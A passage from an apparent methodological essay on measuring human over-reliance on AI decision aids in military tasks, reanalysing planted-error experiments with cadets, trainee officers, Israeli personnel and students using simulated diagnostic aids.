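A d′ of 0 would mean that an officer reported planted errors no more often than clean items. Adams distinguishes the two much better than Brook. Her positive c means that she needs a fairly strong impression before she reports anything, while Brook's negative c means that she reports readily. A low threshold can be sensible. If a colleague spends two minutes checking each of Brook's false alarms, the total is 16 minutes, which a commander might gladly accept to avoid running out of fuel. But in this case Brook's extra reports didn't catch any additional errors.

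The formulas don't work when an officer finds every error, because z(1) is infinite. A common correction, applied to every officer, adds half a report to each count and one item to each total. Adams's rates become 3.5/5 and 2.5/17, and her d′ falls to 1.57. If she had caught all four errors, it would have been 2.33, about three-quarters of a point higher. Because one catch changes the score this much, d′ from four errors is a poor measure of one individual, though the average over a large group can still be informative.

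### Recording an answer before the advice

If Brook signs an estimate with a wrong fuel total, the draft may have misled her, or she may have made the same mistake on her own. d′ can't distinguish these cases. One solution is to have participants answer alone, then show them the advice and let them change their answer. Twenty of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this sequence, at least in part, and the West Point study used it too.

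In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) built two measures on the design. Both measures count only cases where the participant's first answer differs from the advice, because a participant who already agreed with the advice may not have relied on it.

Relative AI reliance = (wrong first answers that participants changed to match right advice) / (all wrong first answers followed by right advice)

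Relative self-reliance = (right first answers that participants kept against wrong advice) / (all right first answers followed by wrong advice)

They tested these measures with 200 people recruited online, who judged whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake. The software's advice was right on eight reviews and wrong on the other eight. Half of the participants also saw the words that had most influenced the software.

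| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Participants who saw only the advice changed their answers almost equally often whether it was right or wrong. They gave up 29.6% of their wrong answers when the advice was right and 28.1% of their right answers when it was wrong. People who could not tell the difference and mostly kept their first answers would show the same pattern. Schemmer and colleagues took the 71.9% of right answers that participants kept as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the similar rates make that doubtful. Highlighted words raised the number of useful changes, though only at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). The task may explain much of this, since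 participants did little better than chance before they saw any advice, whereas an officer with a fuel annex can look up the answer.

A fuel total also allows responses between following and rejecting. Weight of advice, one of the measures that Ibrahim and colleagues describe, captures them:

Weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

An officer who first calculates 96,000 litres, sees 69,000 in the draft and settles on 82,500 has a weight of 0.5. She hasn't accepted the planted figure, but she will send nine tankers, one too few. Scorers should therefore record whether the final figure is good enough for the plan, as well as whether it matches the planted one.

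### Wrong advice that repeats the participant's own mistake

Suppose an officer mistakenly uses the annex's fuel rate for a lighter vehicle and calculates 72,000 litres. The planted draft contains the same mistake, so she sees that the totals match and signs. Whether this counts as harm by the aid depends on the scoring system. The table shows the four possible outcomes of wrong advice under three systems that Raees and Papangelis compare. They call the system that scores only the final answer "traditional" and attribute the last one to Cabitza and colleagues.

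| First answer | Final answer | Traditional | Schemmer and colleagues | Cabitza and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not scored | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not scored | Detrimental reliance |

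The officer with 72,000 litres is in the last row. Like Schemmer and colleagues, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) holds that nobody can infer reliance when the first answer and the advice agree. This is correct about reliance, but leaving these cases out can discard much of the data. In the hotel experiment, participants were wrong on about 45% of reviews before they saw advice. If that also held for the eight reviews with wrong advice, the measures ignored three or four of them per person.

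The missing cases, in which wrong advice confirms a wrong first answer, may also be among the most harmful. In *Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction*, 35 students did 60 trials in which they matched a reference image to one of five rotated versions, first alone and then with an automated suggestion. They did worst when the automation confirmed a wrong first answer, and their trust in it also fell furthest after those trials. The poor scores are partly inevitable, since the students began with the wrong answer and the advice gave them no reason to reconsider. But an officer who might have redone her sum will probably stop checking once the draft gives the same answer. The results should report these cases separately from those in which wrong advice overturned a right answer.

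### The unaided control group

Asking participants for their own answer before they see the AI's suggestion can change the behaviour the study is meant to measure. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, used this to reduce over-reliance. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI. In one condition, they had to choose before seeing its suggestion. Taken together, that condition and two others that forced or encouraged people to think first reduced over-reliance, compared with showing the suggestion and its explanation at once. Officers who normally open the AI's draft first might therefore accept more errors at work than in a study where they give their own answer first.

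The evidence is mixed. Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again, and found no clear difference in accuracy between those who answered before seeing the advice and those who saw it with the question. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reanalysed the data and questioned that conclusion because the best attainable scores differed between the two groups.

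Collecting an officer's own answer before she sees the draft is difficult in staff work, because she would have to write the whole estimate. Asking her only for the fuel total would show her where to look. An unaided control group, which gets the same source papers and the same time but no draft, avoids this problem.

Suppose 40 officers receive the planted draft and 18 (45%) sign a wrong fuel total. Of another 40, randomly assigned to work unaided, 6 (15%) also get the total wrong. The draft then accounts for about 30 of the 45 percentage points. Without the control group, a reader might blame the draft for all 18 mistakes. Some unaided officers may run out of time, and the results should show them separately, because an estimate with no fuel total is also a failure.

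Comparison with the control group measures how much harm the draft did overall, but it can't identify which officers were misled. A large study could also include a before-and-after group. That group needs its own comparison, since people sometimes change their minds without any advice. In the West Point study, participants who received no recommendation moved on without a second look at the aircraft, so the study couldn't measure how often a second look alone would have changed an answer.

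### What the mistakes cost

Guo and colleagues object to the usual definitions of over-reliance and under-reliance because they can contradict each other. When people with an AI aid do worse than the AI alone, researchers often conclude that they under-relied on it. Yet in several such experiments, most of the lost performance came from following wrong advice, which counts as over-reliance. Guo and colleagues instead start from the score that each way of using the advice would produce.

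In an invented case, an officer and a decision aid disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a bridge can carry a loaded tanker. The aid is right on 70 and the officer on 30. A right decision earns one point, and the source papers contain enough evidence to settle every question. The officer follows the aid on 80 questions, 60 where it is right and 20 where it is wrong. She overrides it on the other 20 and is right on 10.

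| Way of deciding | Points |
|---|---|
| Always follow the aid, the better of the two advisers | 70 |
| Follow the aid whenever it is right, and only then | 100 |
| Follow the aid on 80 questions, chosen as well as possible | 90 |
| What the officer actually did | 70 |

She could gain at most 100 − 70, or 30 points, by combining her judgement with the aid's. She loses 10 of those points, a third of the possible gain, because she follows the aid on 80 questions when 70 would be ideal. Guo and colleagues call this reliance loss. She loses the other 20, two-thirds of the gain, because she follows the aid on the wrong questions, which they call discrimination loss. Telling her to trust the aid less would address only the reliance loss. To reduce the discrimination loss, she needs a better way to tell which answers are wrong, perhaps a link from each claim to its source.

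Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one, people answered questions from a law school admission test with AI help, and the original researchers suspected that explanations had made them rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. Another experiment used hotel reviews, and there the AI was so much better than the participants that even choosing perfectly when to follow it would have improved little on always following it, so the experiment could hardly have shown people improving on the AI.

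The hard part for a military study is agreeing on how to assign points. Few commanders would count a battalion without fuel and an hour lost to needless checking as equal mistakes, and they might disagree on how much worse one is than the other. The benchmark is also difficult to calculate for staff products, because every case is different. Guo and colleagues had to treat their observed data as the whole truth, which overstates what a perfect decision-maker could achieve, and then repeat the analysis with a more cautious estimate.

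### How the denominator changes the rate

Simple rates are easier to understand, but readers need to know the denominator. Suppose 20 officers each receive 20 outputs from a decision aid, 5 of them planted errors, for a total of 400 outputs, 100 of them wrong. The officers follow 30 of the wrong outputs and 270 of the right ones. Before seeing the outputs, they gave their own answers, and in 40 of the 100 cases where the aid was wrong, they had made the same mistake. They followed the aid in 18 of those 40 cases, and in 12 of the 60 they had first answered correctly.

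| Question | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| What share of all outputs were errors that officers followed? | 30 / 400 | 7.5% |
| What share of the advice they followed was wrong? | 30 / 300 | 10% |
| How often did wrong advice overturn a right first answer? | 12 / 60 | 20% |
| How often did they follow wrong advice? | 30 / 100 | 30% |

A writer could call any of these the over-reliance rate. The 30% is the acceptance rate, and it is the best choice for most purposes. The weakness of the 7.5% is that the experimenter can halve it by adding 400 clean items, even if officers treat the errors exactly as before. The West Point results show how much the denominator matters, since the rate was 3.9% when trials with right advice were included and an adjusted 8.3% on trials with wrong advice alone.

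A detection rate depends on whether it counts errors on pages the officers never opened. If officers report 45 of 100 planted errors but never opened the pages that held 25 of them, they caught 45% of all the errors and 60% of those they could have seen. A good report gives both rates, because the 45% measures how well the review protected the plan and the 60% measures how well the officers read the pages they opened.

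### Why 100 answers are not 100 people

The 30% acceptance rate comes from 100 answers given by only 20 officers. Answers from the same person tend to be alike, because some people check everything and others check nothing. Skitka's data on the simulated aircraft show this pattern. Students followed 65% of the wrong directives on average. If every student had had the same 65% chance of following each one, about 8% of them would have followed all six, but 23% did.

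The likeness between one person's answers reduces the information they carry. A standard approximation is:

Effective number of answers = total answers / [1 + (answers per person − 1) × ρ]

ρ (rho) is the correlation between answers from the same person. It is 0 if they are no more alike than answers from different people, and 1 if each person always responds the same way. With 100 answers, five per officer, and a ρ of 0.4, the effective number of independent answers is 100 / 2.6, or about 38. Wrongly treating all 100 answers as independent would give a 95% confidence interval of 21% to 39% for the acceptance rate. The corrected interval is about 16% to 44%, which is wide enough to hide most differences between two training courses.

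Answers from the same officer are related, so researchers can calculate one rate per officer and compare officers, or adjust the margins of error to account for this, as the West Point researchers did. Answers about the same error are related too. If all 20 officers see the same five errors and one error is unusually easy to spot, it raises everyone's detection rate, and recruiting more officers won't correct that. Researchers who want to generalise beyond those five errors have to write more and give different officers different ones.

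## What have planted errors shown in military tasks?

Most military experiments with planted errors have used aids that identify objects such as aircraft or weapons, and participants could usually check the answer by looking more closely at the same screen. The results appear to conflict, in large part because the researchers counted different things. West Point cadets followed about one wrong recommendation in twelve. Wrong labels had no detectable effect on Australian trainee officers, and a study of 2,015 Israeli military personnel found distrust of AI advice.

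### Status or recommendation

Crocoll and Coury (1990), in *Status or Recommendation*, gave participants in a simulated air-defence task a decision aid that sometimes made mistakes. Some participants received status information, meaning the aid's estimate of what an aircraft was, some received a recommendation of what to do about it, and others received both. All three kinds of help improved performance when the aid was right. When it was wrong, performance suffered least among participants who had only status information.

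A likely reason is that status information leaves the decision to the operator. Someone who reads "hostile" still has to decide whether to fire, and may check the aircraft's course and speed first, whereas someone who reads "fire" can simply comply. In the fuel scenario, a wrong number of vehicles is a status error, while "send seven tankers" is a recommendation that already contains the mistake.

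Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a similar pattern in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*. Their 18 participants decided which friendly unit should engage which enemy target. One version of the automated aid only organised the relevant information, while three others gave progressively firmer advice, from a ranked list of options to a single choice. The aid was right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other.

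People worked faster with accurate advice than by hand, and were less accurate when the advice was wrong. With the 80% aid, all three forms of advice reduced accuracy more than information alone when they were wrong. With the 60% aid, wrong information and wrong advice both reduced accuracy. Eighteen people are too few to establish the size of these effects, but the pattern matches Crocoll and Coury's. A detection rate for one kind of output may therefore not apply to another, even when the underlying mistake is the same.

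### Nine thousand members of the public

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger experiment with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The samples were nationally representative except in China and Russia, which included only city residents. Participants practised on five aircraft and then identified ten more as friendly or enemy, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. The last five were harder because the images hid more.

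After each first answer, participants usually received a second opinion and could change their minds. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether its identification was right or wrong. These combinations made eight conditions, and in a ninth, participants got no advice and could not change their answer. Because correctness was random, about half of the advice was wrong whatever the adviser's supposed training, which made it no better than guessing between the two possible answers. Participants had no way of knowing this.

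Participants changed their answer after 23% of the recommendations. Horowitz and Kahn mainly examined whether familiarity with AI affected this. They combined questions about knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. They interpreted this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it.

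The curve is weaker evidence about automation bias than it seems, because it includes every change of answer, whether someone gave up a right answer for wrong advice or corrected a mistake. It therefore shows how readily people defer to an algorithm, and deferring more may help them as well as hurt them. The upper end of the knowledge scale is also based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both AI knowledge questions correctly.

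A more basic problem is that most participants could barely do the task. They identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, or 53%, compared with 50% for guessing, even though they had no time limit and got feedback after each one. Someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart has no grounds for rejecting a wrong identification, and it is sensible for them to accept help from a supposedly well-tested adviser. Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a fair stand-in for the junior personnel who would do this work because they saw no reason to expect the two groups to differ at the task, but their next experiment showed that the groups do differ.

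### The West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn and Horowitz repeated the experiment at the US Military Academy with Laura Resnick Samotin, who works there. *What is Human in Judgment?* reports that 236 of the 529 cadets in a required course on international relations took part, for a bonus of 0.1% of the course's points. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the original survey aged 25 or younger who had attended university.

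The main analysis included only the easier rounds in which the advice came from the AI. In the harder rounds, one of the identifying features was completely hidden, so nobody could have confirmed that the advice was wrong. The restriction is sound, and many studies of AI advice lack an equivalent.

| | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Times participants switched to a wrong answer on wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
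| Share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Adjusted estimate, wrong-advice rounds only | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| 95% confidence interval for the adjusted estimate | 4.4% to 12.1% | 15.0% to 21.3% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% rates include rounds with right advice in the denominator, which were about half of all rounds because the correctness of the advice was random. Without those rounds, the rate is roughly 20 out of 258 (7.8%) for the cadets and 143 out of 796 (18.0%) for the public. These rates are almost the same as the adjusted estimates, which come from a statistical model of 870 wrong-advice rounds that controls for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and AI background. Nearly all of the gap between 3.9% and 8.3% therefore comes from the denominator rather than the adjustment.

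Even the 8.3% includes rounds in which a participant's first answer already matched the wrong advice. The study did not count these participants as following the advice, because they had nothing to change. If first answers in the rounds with wrong advice were about as accurate as in the practice rounds (77% for cadets and 52% for the public), wrong advice overturned roughly 11% of the cadets' right answers and 35% of the public's. These estimates are rough because the scored rounds had a time limit and partly hidden features, but they suggest that the true gap between the groups may be wider than the published one.

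The same arithmetic raises doubts about the study's other main result. The researchers reported algorithm aversion, or failure to follow right advice, in 229 of the cadets' 516 rounds (44.4%) and 718 of the public's 1,592 (45.1%). They concluded that both groups were much more likely to reject right advice than to accept wrong advice. But only about 258 of the cadets' rounds had right advice, so 229 rejections would mean that cadets rejected it almost nine times in ten. Cadets could identify 77% of aircraft unaided, so they would usually have agreed with right advice from the start. The researchers seem to have counted that agreement as rejection.

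The researchers describe a filter for advice that contradicted the first answer, but the number of rounds suggests that they didn't apply it to the denominator. The cadets completed 2,360 rounds, of which half were easier and four-ninths came with AI advice. That makes about 524 easier rounds with advice, close to the 516 in the table. The study may therefore show little about whether cadets were too suspicious of the AI, and a new analysis limited to wrong first answers could settle this.

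### Why the cadets did better

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the cadets' advantage, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets scored higher on every measure of AI background. Yet in the model of the 870 rounds with wrong advice, neither AI background nor trust in AI predicted who followed that advice. If knowing about AI protected people, those with more AI background should have followed the wrong advice less often.

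Skill at the task is a simpler explanation. A cadet who can see that the wings match the enemy's design has a reason to overrule the AI, whatever she thinks of algorithms. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but five practice aircraft measure ability only crudely, so skill probably still explains part of the gap between the groups. Motivation may also matter, since the cadets volunteered for a study run through their own course, while survey companies recruited the public. The cadets also all attended an American academy, and the comparison group came from nine countries. A fairer test would compare cadets with students at selective civilian universities, after enough practice that both groups could identify the aircraft equally well.

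Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% of the time when it was described as still in training, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. (These rates come from the paper's discussion. Its summary tables put the overall rate of switching about twice as high in both groups, without an explanation.) The researchers took the cadets' response to the test record as a sign of good judgement, and paying attention to such a record is a good habit when it is honest. But in this experiment the well-tested adviser was wrong as often as the other one, so the cadets were responding to an unsupported claim, and a contractor's brochure might have the same effect on them.

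The two samples were also surveyed three years apart, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. ChatGPT was released at the end of 2022. The researchers argue that the gap doesn't matter because recognising an aircraft from its shape requires no knowledge of technology, and because the average person still knows little about AI. The first argument doesn't address the other thing the experiment measured, which was whether people believed a machine that disagreed with them. Three years of using chatbots could have made people less trusting, by showing them that fluent answers can be wrong, or more trusting, by getting them used to asking a machine first. The researchers also attribute part of the cadets' higher AI scores to greater exposure since 2022. Surveying a new public sample in the same month as the cadets would have removed the problem.

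The study could not measure omission errors, as the researchers acknowledge, because every participant had to identify every aircraft before any advice appeared. Participants in the condition without advice then moved on. An omission test needs an aid that people rely on for prompts and that sometimes fails to give one. For example, the aid could highlight enemy aircraft on a crowded display, and the experimenter could leave one unmarked. Skitka's students missed about two in five of the events for which their aid gave no prompt, so cadets who rarely follow wrong advice may still fail to notice a missing alert.

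### Australian trainee officers and the video labels

*What is Human in Judgment?* describes its findings as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but an Australian team had run a similar test some months earlier, in August and September 2024. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recruited 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each played the gunner of a remote weapon protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. They watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, each showing someone of unknown intentions, and clicked the mouse if they decided to shoot.

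The researchers filmed volunteers in two settings. In the first, a person in military or civilian clothes emerged from a cabin with a rifle or a camera. In the second, a man or a woman walked past with a gun or a phone. Each scene had three versions, with correct labels, incorrect labels or none, which made 24 combinations. The labels imitated software that draws a box around an object and names it, and half of the labelled scenes had wrong labels. Participants had orders to fire only on positive identification of hostile intent, so the correct response was to shoot at an armed threat and hold fire otherwise.

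The labels made no statistically significant difference to the share of correct decisions. The researchers suggested that some participants may have ignored the labels because they had been warned the labels could be wrong, and that people may trust their own eyes over an unfamiliar machine, especially when a life is at stake. The experiment can't test the first explanation because every participant received the warning. Giving it to a random half would have shown its effect.

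It is unclear whether there is a null result for either explanation to account for. Dobos and colleagues reported no power analysis, which would have estimated how large an effect the study could detect. Their published estimates allow a rough substitute if their model uses log odds, as is usual for yes-or-no choices. For the first setting in higher resolution, the estimated effect of correct against incorrect labels was 0.00, with a standard error of 0.21, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.41 to 0.41. At the upper limit, participants would make the right decision in 78% of scenes with correct labels and 61% of scenes with incorrect ones. The best single estimate is no loss, but the data can't rule out a loss of 17 percentage points.

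An effect like the one at West Point, where wrong advice misled cadets about one time in twelve, would fall well within that margin. The other three estimates, for the second setting and for lower-resolution footage, are less precise. The experiment produced 972 decisions, an average of 243 for each of the four estimates, of which perhaps 80 involved a wrong label. Halving the margin of error would take about four times as many participants, or more than 300.

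The estimates also imply that difficulty differed greatly between the two settings. The percentages below come from the same calculation, averaged over clothing or gender and over the three label types.

| Implied share of correct decisions | Armed person (shoot) | Unarmed person (hold fire) |
|---|---|---|
| Cabin, higher resolution | 93% | 29% |
| Cabin, lower resolution | 82% | 14% |
| Passer-by, higher resolution | 96% | 94% |
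| Passer-by, lower resolution | 98% | 87% |

In the second setting, participants were right so often that correct labels could hardly improve their accuracy, and wrong labels could mislead them only if they disregarded plain evidence. The first setting is more troubling because most participants seem to have shot the person with the camera, even in the clearer footage.

Dobos and colleagues concluded that the trainees relied on direct perception and were confident in it. They may well have been confident, but their perception was often wrong in the cabin scenes, where a correct label should have been able to correct many errors. Perhaps the camera was hard to recognise, which would have given them good reason to consult the label. Or perhaps some trainees disagreed with the answer key because they thought that a stranger who approached their colleagues in hostile territory met the standard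 for opening fire. Asking a few experienced gunners to judge the unlabelled clips beforehand would have distinguished these explanations. Until someone does, the cabin scenes provide a weaker ground truth than the rifle or camera in the actor's hands suggests.

The type of aid may also matter. The labels gave status information and left the decision to shoot to the participant, whereas the West Point adviser gave the complete answer to the question on the screen. Crocoll and Coury's result would predict the lack of a clear effect in Australia, though the Australian study is too small to confirm it.

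### The Israeli experiments

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a much larger military study published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, concluded the opposite of what many critics of military AI expected. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a close replica of a real AI system for selecting targets and tested how it affected combat decisions. They reported strong evidence of aversion to the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and found that explaining the AI's recommendations reduced this aversion.

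*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross in which participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from an AI system. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautioned that this was a single study with clear limitations.

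Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's account mentions a right answer for any of the strikes. Nor does the project description in the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, which gives the aim as learning whether decision-makers would defer more to AI intelligence or to human analysts. All three describe a study of willingness to act on a source. If the strikes had no known right answer, the study contained no planted errors, and its results show how the source affected approval but not whether approval was wise.

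A comparison between sources can still usefully show that the word "AI" makes people hesitate, if the researchers assigned the sources at random and kept the strikes alike. It can't show that the hesitation was a mistake. Aversion in the strict sense means rejecting an algorithm that deserves more trust than it gets, so showing it requires knowing how often the algorithm was right. A lower approval rate also doesn't rule out automation bias. Suppose that personnel review 100 strike files, of which 75 are sound and 25 are based on a planted mistake, such as an outdated address.

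| Source of the recommendation | Sound files approved (of 75) | Flawed files approved (of 25) | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human officers | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| AI, first possibility | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| AI, second possibility | 42 | 18 | 60 |

Approvals fall from 75 to 60 in both AI rows, so a study that recorded only total approvals would show the same apparent aversion to the AI in each. In the first row, personnel catch more flawed files and reject only a few more sound ones. In the second, they approve fewer strikes from the AI but accept more of its mistakes.

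The finding about explanations is ambiguous for the same reason. Extra detail might have helped participants judge which recommendations were sound, or it might have made every recommendation more persuasive. The West Point researchers cite evidence that explanations can encourage misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding. A planted-error version would include source data that contradicts some recommendations and test whether participants given explanations reject more of those than participants without them.

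Approval also seems to have been higher among men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary, according to a reader who commented on the abstract at Schneier on Security and gave page references to the paper. Such differences are unsurprising if a strike's acceptability is partly a matter of values, and they make it harder to write an answer key. An error about a fact in the file, such as the address, would avoid this problem.

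Another commenter wondered how to reconcile the result with a passage in the paper about the war in Gaza. The paper mentions reports that operators of an Israeli system called Lavender approved some targets in as little as 20 seconds. The West Point researchers think that the early reporting was probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the speed of approval came from an order, and an experiment that scores the answers of individuals at a screen would not detect that effect.

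The source of the advice mattered far less at West Point, where cadets switched their answers 6.5% of the time after AI advice and 6.1% after advice from a human analyst. Higher stakes could explain the difference, since the Israeli participants were deciding whether to kill people and possibly bystanders, while the cadets were sorting pictures of aircraft. The participants' experience could also explain it, as could the cadets' ability to check the advice against the picture. Separating these explanations would require an experiment with strikes at different levels of collateral damage and a planted factual error in some files at each level.

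### Language-model staff drafts

None of these experiments gave serving officers a staff draft written by a language model with an error planted in it, though some tested parts of this combination. The cadets and trainee officers encountered planted errors in tasks using images and video, but they were not yet commissioned. The Israeli study tested military personnel on a realistic system, apparently without known errors. Price and colleagues connected a language model to a tactical simulation, but their users were civilians. The physicians in Pakistan received altered ChatGPT suggestions, but they were diagnosing patients.

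The missing combination matters because a draft requires a different kind of checking. The cadets made one decision per aircraft, in seconds, with the evidence in view. A draft logistics estimate may contain 30 claims whose sources are spread over several annexes, and the officer has to work out which claims to check. She can also correct a figure, query it or leave it out, whereas the cadets could only keep or change an answer.

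The acceptance rates in the existing studies therefore give a staff very little guidance. If each draft contained three wrong claims and officers accepted 8.3% of them, as the cadets did, about one error would get through in every four drafts. If they accepted 65%, as Skitka found among students with a simulated cockpit aid, about two would get through in every draft.

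## What happens when a decision aid fails for the first time?

An average over several errors can hide the first-failure effect, the unusually poor response to the first error of an aid that has so far been right. Suppose 30 officers each review a series of drafts that contains five planted errors in total. Twelve officers (40%) accept the first error, and the group accepts 18 of the 120 later errors (15%). The acceptance rate over all 150 errors is 20%, half the rate for the first error.

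The standard design starts with a run of correct outputs, long enough for participants to form an opinion of the aid. Then one error appears unannounced. More correct outputs follow, with at least one further error, to show whether participants' response to the aid recovers. For example, an officer might review ten correct fuel estimates, then see the incorrect 69,000 litres in the eleventh and another wrong total in the fifteenth. A group without the aid should work on the same cases, since the eleventh may be harder than the others.

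*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports a sharp recovery of this kind. Twenty-three engineering students ran a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft, whose valves and sensors occasionally broke. An automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair. In the 100-minute test, the aid announced the first nine faults correctly and gave no alarm for the tenth. Among students whose aid had worked perfectly in training, 80% overlooked the tenth fault until the system had reached a critical state. Three faults later the aid again gave no alarm, and only 22% overlooked the fault. These percentages imply eight of ten students and then two of nine, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

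### Checking, trust and expectation

Researchers usually explain the effect in one of three ways, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What the experimenter varies or records | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| People check less as correct outputs accumulate | Which evidence each person opened | People who accept the error opened less evidence |
| A good record builds trust | The number of correct outputs before the error, and ratings of trust | Longer runs lead to more acceptances |
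| People don't expect an error at all | Whether they have met a failure before | One earlier failure reduces acceptances |

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) proposed two opposing feedback loops. In the first, each correct output raises trust, so people check the aid less. As long as the aid keeps working, checking less does no harm, so they check even less the next time. In the second, a failure lowers trust and people check more. The researchers expected a failure to have a stronger effect than any single success.

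### Following advice against evidence on the screen

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested these ideas in two experiments with the spacecraft simulation. In the first, 14 students diagnosed every fault by hand, and 42 worked with an aid that diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly and then got one wrong. Eighteen of the 42 (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis, although the researchers had told them to check each diagnosis before they acted on it. Thirteen of the 14 unaided students identified the same fault, so it was not difficult.

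The aid came in three versions. One only named the fault, another also listed the steps to take, and the last carried out those steps once the student confirmed. Respectively, 43%, 50% and 36% of students followed the wrong diagnosis, and the differences were not significant. Going by Crocoll and Coury's result, the version that only named the fault should have done the least damage. But each version had only 14 users, and the 95% interval around the 36% runs from 16% to 61%, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

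The simulation hid each instrument reading until a student clicked on it, then displayed it for ten seconds, so the researchers had a log of which readings each student opened. The log contradicts the simplest version of the first explanation. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, only seven had skipped a necessary reading, and the other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong.

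Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who missed it spent the same time as usual. Manzey and colleagues concluded that some students had checked the readings without taking in what was on the screen. The timing alone can't establish this, because the students who caught the error may have looked longer as a result of noticing that a reading was wrong.

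Their second experiment added a memory test. The researchers gave 88 students the most automated version of the aid and stopped the simulation as soon as each student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis at the end. They then asked which readings the student had opened and what those had shown. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis:

| What the log and the memory test showed | Students |
|---|---|
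| Had not opened all the necessary readings | 6 |
| Had opened them all but could not correctly report what they showed | 4 |
| Had opened them all, reported them correctly and followed the aid anyway | 1 |

Three of the four students in the middle row said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's wrong diagnosis implied, but it had been much lower. Only 4 of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis failed to recall all the readings they had checked.

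Memory may also have played a part, since a student who had just accepted the diagnosis could have inferred afterwards what the flow must have been and reported that. Either way, the result is a reason for caution in studies of staff products. Software that records whether an officer opened the fuel annex can show that she had the chance to catch the error, but not that she checked the 69,000 figure against anything. A short question right after she signs, such as how many vehicles the annex lists, would help separate officers who read the annex from those who only opened it.

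### Does a longer clean record make things worse?

The second experiment also varied the students' history with the aid. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Within each half, it then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a wrong one at the end. Each of the four groups had 22 students.

| Students who followed the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Both |
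|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

An earlier failure cut the number of students who followed the aid from nine to two. Manzey and colleagues reported a p-value below 0.03, but an exact test, which suits small counts better, gives about 0.05. The difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

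Students were no more likely to follow the aid's final error after a longer run of correct diagnoses. If anything, those who had seen no earlier failure did better after 20 correct diagnoses than after 5. This is evidence against the idea that each success makes people more likely to follow a later error, at least within a two-hour session. Manzey and colleagues acknowledged that in real work these effects develop over months and years.

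Students in the groups that had 20 correct diagnoses rated their trust between the 30-minute blocks. Among those with no early failure, trust rose over the first three blocks and fell sharply after the final error. Among those with an early failure, trust dropped at once, and the researchers estimated that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for the drop. These students kept checking as their trust returned, and over the whole session they opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for students with no early failure.

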